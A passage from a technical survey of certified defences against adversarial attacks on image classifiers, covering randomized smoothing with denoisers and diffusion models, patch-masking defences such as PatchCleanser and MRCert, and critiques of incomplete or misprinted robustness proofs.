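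The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. An attacker who moves x by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers with the same p, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For a share p of the original cloud to lie on the correct side, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the winning class keeps a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

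of the votes, which is more than half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < R. A classifier with such a boundary could exist, so p alone cannot justify a larger radius. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which could be a neural network of any size.

For example, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This covers an attacker who changes one colour value by up to 163 steps out of 255, or a thousand values by five steps each. But a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if the attacker changes them all equally, the certificate covers only 0.64/√150,528 per value, or about 0.4/255. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about 19 times larger.

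The defender cannot compute p exactly for a neural network, so they estimate a lower bound from random draws. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993. That limits the radius to 3.2σ, even for a classifier that never makes a mistake.

### Adding a denoiser

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy pictures, which makes p small. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images to avoid this. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, instead left the classifier unchanged and placed a denoiser D in front of it, so each vote is f(D(x + z)). The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as one classifier.

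Researchers usually report certified accuracy for these systems, which is the share of test images that get the correct label with at least a given radius. At a radius of about 0.5 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary network from 4% to 33%. The figure was 31% when Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using other networks instead of the protected one. A customer can therefore use the method on someone else's model, and Salman and colleagues demonstrated this on four commercial image services. On CIFAR-10, training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's labels worked better than training it to reduce pixel error, as Liao and colleagues had found with their guided denoiser.

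Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. They pick the time step at which the diffusion model's noise matches the noise that smoothing adds:

σ² = (1 − α)/α

The method multiplies the noisy image by √α, where α is the factor from the first step of DiffPure, and runs the network once to estimate the clean image. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at several ℓ2 radii, using the best noise level for each radius.

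| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |

Part of the improvement with diffusion models comes from stronger classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 63.0% with a classifier trained on a much larger dataset, and 55.7% with one trained only on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the second classifier on denoised images raised this to 63.8%.

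They also found that running the full random reverse process made the classifier less accurate than running the network once. With a lot of noise, a single run gave a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the full process added sharp details that were often wrong. A deterministic process with many steps did better than a single run, so the fresh noise at each step probably caused the drop in accuracy.

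*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random reverse process but repeats it. It purifies each noisy copy 40 times, using ten steps each time, and takes a majority vote among the results. That majority counts as one vote in the outer smoothing procedure. Each noisy copy therefore requires 400 runs of the diffusion network.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. When Xiao and colleagues reran the method of Carlini and colleagues on ImageNet, it scored 74.0% at radius 0.5 instead of the published 71.1%, so DensePure's advantage there is about four points rather than seven. On CIFAR-10 the rerun scored 56.2% instead of the published 63.0%. DensePure's 64.6% is 8.4 points above the rerun but only 1.6 above the published result.

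Later work has tried to get better results from the same theorem. No single noise level suits every radius. In the ImageNet tests of Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.25 certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1, while σ = 1 certified 50.0% at radius 0.5 and 42.0% at radius 1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to avoid using one noise level for all images, again with a diffusion model as the denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate the errors that a diffusion denoiser makes when it misjudges the added noise. It reports the best certified ℓ2 accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

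### What the denoiser contributes to the proof

The certificate comes from the added noise and the vote. A better denoiser raises p, which enlarges the radius. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.16. But the proof does not require the denoiser to identify δ. Salman and colleagues write that their denoisers are "not intended to remove the adversarial noise", only the Gaussian noise that the defender added. On a 224-by-224 colour image with σ = 0.5, the added noise has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certificate at p = 0.9 covers a δ of length at most 0.64.

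If a denoiser returned the same picture of a panda for every input, the classifier would label every noisy copy "panda", p would be 1, and the certified radius would be unlimited. Certified accuracy would reveal this failure because it counts only correct labels. But like robust accuracy, it does not measure how close the denoised image is to the original.

Xiao and colleagues do offer a theory of what the purified image will be. They prove that an ideal reverse process, starting from x', returns a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

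p(x) · exp(−‖x − x'‖₂² / 2σ²)

where p(x) is now how common x is among clean images. This is Bayes' rule for an image with random noise, and it favours images that are both common and close to x'. They then study a simplified purifier that always returns the image with the highest density. The original x beats an image w of another class if

(x' − x) · (w − x) < ½‖w − x‖₂² + σ² log(p(x)/p(w))

If x and w are equally common, the defence returns x as long as x' is closer to x than to w. If w is much more common than x, the defence can return w even when x' is closer to x. If the difference in frequency is large enough, it returns w even when nobody has attacked the image.

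The label is also correct if purification returns a different image of the right class, as in the paper's own illustration. The abstract nevertheless describes purification as returning "the corresponding clean sample with a high probability". The formula does not support this in general, because the probability can be spread across many similar photographs. DensePure's certified accuracies come from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues and do not rely on this theory.

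### Masking out patches

Separation is easier when the perturbation is a patch. A patch attack, such as a sticker on a road sign, can change one region by any amount but does not change the rest of the image. A mask that covers the whole patch removes all of δ, and every pixel outside the mask keeps its original value. But the mask also hides the content beneath the patch, and the defender does not know where to place the mask.

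Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solve the location problem with a grid of overlapping masks, so that at least one mask covers any patch up to a chosen size. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to cover a patch p pixels wide. Take a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch (2% of the picture) and six mask positions along each side. The masks then start 33 pixels apart and are 64 pixels wide, and there are 36 of them. The defence works as follows:

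1. Classify the picture with each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked picture whose label differs from the most common one, and add every mask to it in turn as a second mask. If its label never changes, return that label.
3. If no label passes this check, return the most common label from the first step.

The theorem requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. The defence then returns the correct label for any patch of the allowed size, wherever the attacker puts it and however much they know. The proof checks each step:

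- The masks cannot all agree on a wrong label in step 1, because one of them covers the patch and gives the correct label.
- A wrong label cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the correct label.
- If the correct label is not the most common one, it passes step 2, because the mask that produced it by covering the patch leaves nothing for a second mask to disturb. Step 3 can therefore return only the correct label.

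On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% on clean images. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, described PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for single labels. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply PatchCleanser's masks to a network's intermediate features instead of the picture.

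The guarantee depends heavily on how accurately the classifier labels masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on the GTSRB traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With two normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% and 4.8% of images. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on clean signs by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

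A more recent paper, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports a higher certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch, but its proof is incomplete. The defence uses one round of masks, with six masks covering each possible patch position. If the labels disagree, it returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the most common class if there is none. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks cover each position, not whether the vote chooses the right class. Even if the six pictures in which a mask hides the patch all get the correct label, the attacker can influence the rest. If one of those also gets the correct label, the correct class appears seven times, not six, and the attacker's class can win as the most common. The 75.5% therefore lacks the kind of proof that supports PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

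PatchCleanser's certificate also requires the clean picture and its true label. Researchers can say what share of a test set is safe, but users cannot tell whether a picture they receive is safe. Running the same check on the received picture, with the classifier's own prediction in place of the true label, does not help if the attack has worked. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that a successfully patched version of a certified picture always fails this check, because the mask that covers the patch changes the label.

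MRCert uses more masks to get around this. Given a patched picture, it looks for one mask that, once applied, keeps the label the same under every combination of three further masks. It reached 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide. The proof assumes that every input is a clean picture with at most one patch, and that the classifier labels the clean picture correctly.

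### A claimed guarantee for a diffusion purifier

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (Wu, Ye and Gu, 2022) describes a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to guide the reverse process. It reached 89.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but under a PGD attack that did not account for the purifier. The paper's guarantees cover ordinary unguided purification, as in DiffPure, rather than this guided method.

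Their first theorem compares the chance of a wrong label with and without an attack. For any δ shorter than r in the ℓ2 norm, and any a > 0,

P(wrong label for x + δ) ≤ eᵃ · P(wrong label for x) + b

b = Φ(r/(2σ) − aσ/r)

where σ² = (1 − α)/α as before. The printed formula for b is slightly different, because it uses 1 − α where the derivation gives the square root. This can make the guarantee look much stronger than it is. With σ = 0.5, r = 0.25 and a = 1, the corrected value of b is 4%, but the printed formula gives about 0.005%.

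If the system mislabels a clean image 5% of the time, then by the corrected formula it will mislabel the attacked image at most 18% of the time for these values. But at DiffPure's usual noise level for CIFAR-10, a typical attack at 8/255 makes the bound exceed 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The theorem limits only the probability of a wrong label, not the distance between the purified image and the clean one. Its proof compares the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images, then uses the fact that no later processing can make them easier to tell apart. The theorem would therefore hold even if the reverse process produced the same unrelated image for every input.

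Wu and colleagues also prove that b shrinks as the purifier adds more noise, and describe this as a stronger guarantee. But more noise also destroys more of the picture, which eventually raises the other term, the chance of mislabelling the clean image. Their final theorem applies the smoothing radius of Cohen and colleagues to a vote over many purified copies. It uses √(1 − α) in place of the larger σ, so the stated radius is valid but smaller than necessary. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this vote certified 44% of images, compared with 40% for ordinary randomized smoothing.

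The guided method is harder to certify because it uses the attacked image at every step, with less noise each time. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies a guided process by using tools from data privacy to limit the total information the steps can reveal about the image. Adding votes raised its certified accuracy but lowered its accuracy on clean images. This certificate also covers only the label.

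### The guarantees compared

The table includes the recovery theorems for dictionaries and generators and DiffPure's distribution theorem.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration within η | The bound holds for every allowed δ, and the classifier's label is constant within η of x | The label, and an image within η of the original |
| Rounding a black-and-white page | Every clean value is 0 or 1, and the ℓ∞ budget is below 0.5 | The exact image |
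| Thaker and colleagues' dictionary theorem | The image and perturbation fit the correct blocks, which are far enough from the others | The class and the attack type |
| Thaker and colleagues' GAN theorem | The image and perturbation fit the model exactly, and the local error bound holds | Convergence to the true image and perturbation |
| DiffPure's distribution theorem | The purifier adds the same noise to clean and attacked images | More similar collections of noisy images, but no particular label or image |
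| Smoothing, with or without a denoiser | The winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, and δ is shorter than R in the ℓ2 norm | The label, with high statistical confidence |
| First theorem of Wu and colleagues, corrected | The purifier is unguided, and δ is shorter than r in the ℓ2 norm | A limit on the chance of a wrong label |
| PatchCleanser | One patch of limited size, and correct labels for the clean picture under every pair of masks | The label |
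| MRCert | The input has at most one patch and passes the check with extra masks, and the classifier is right about the clean picture | The label, even if the input already contains a patch |
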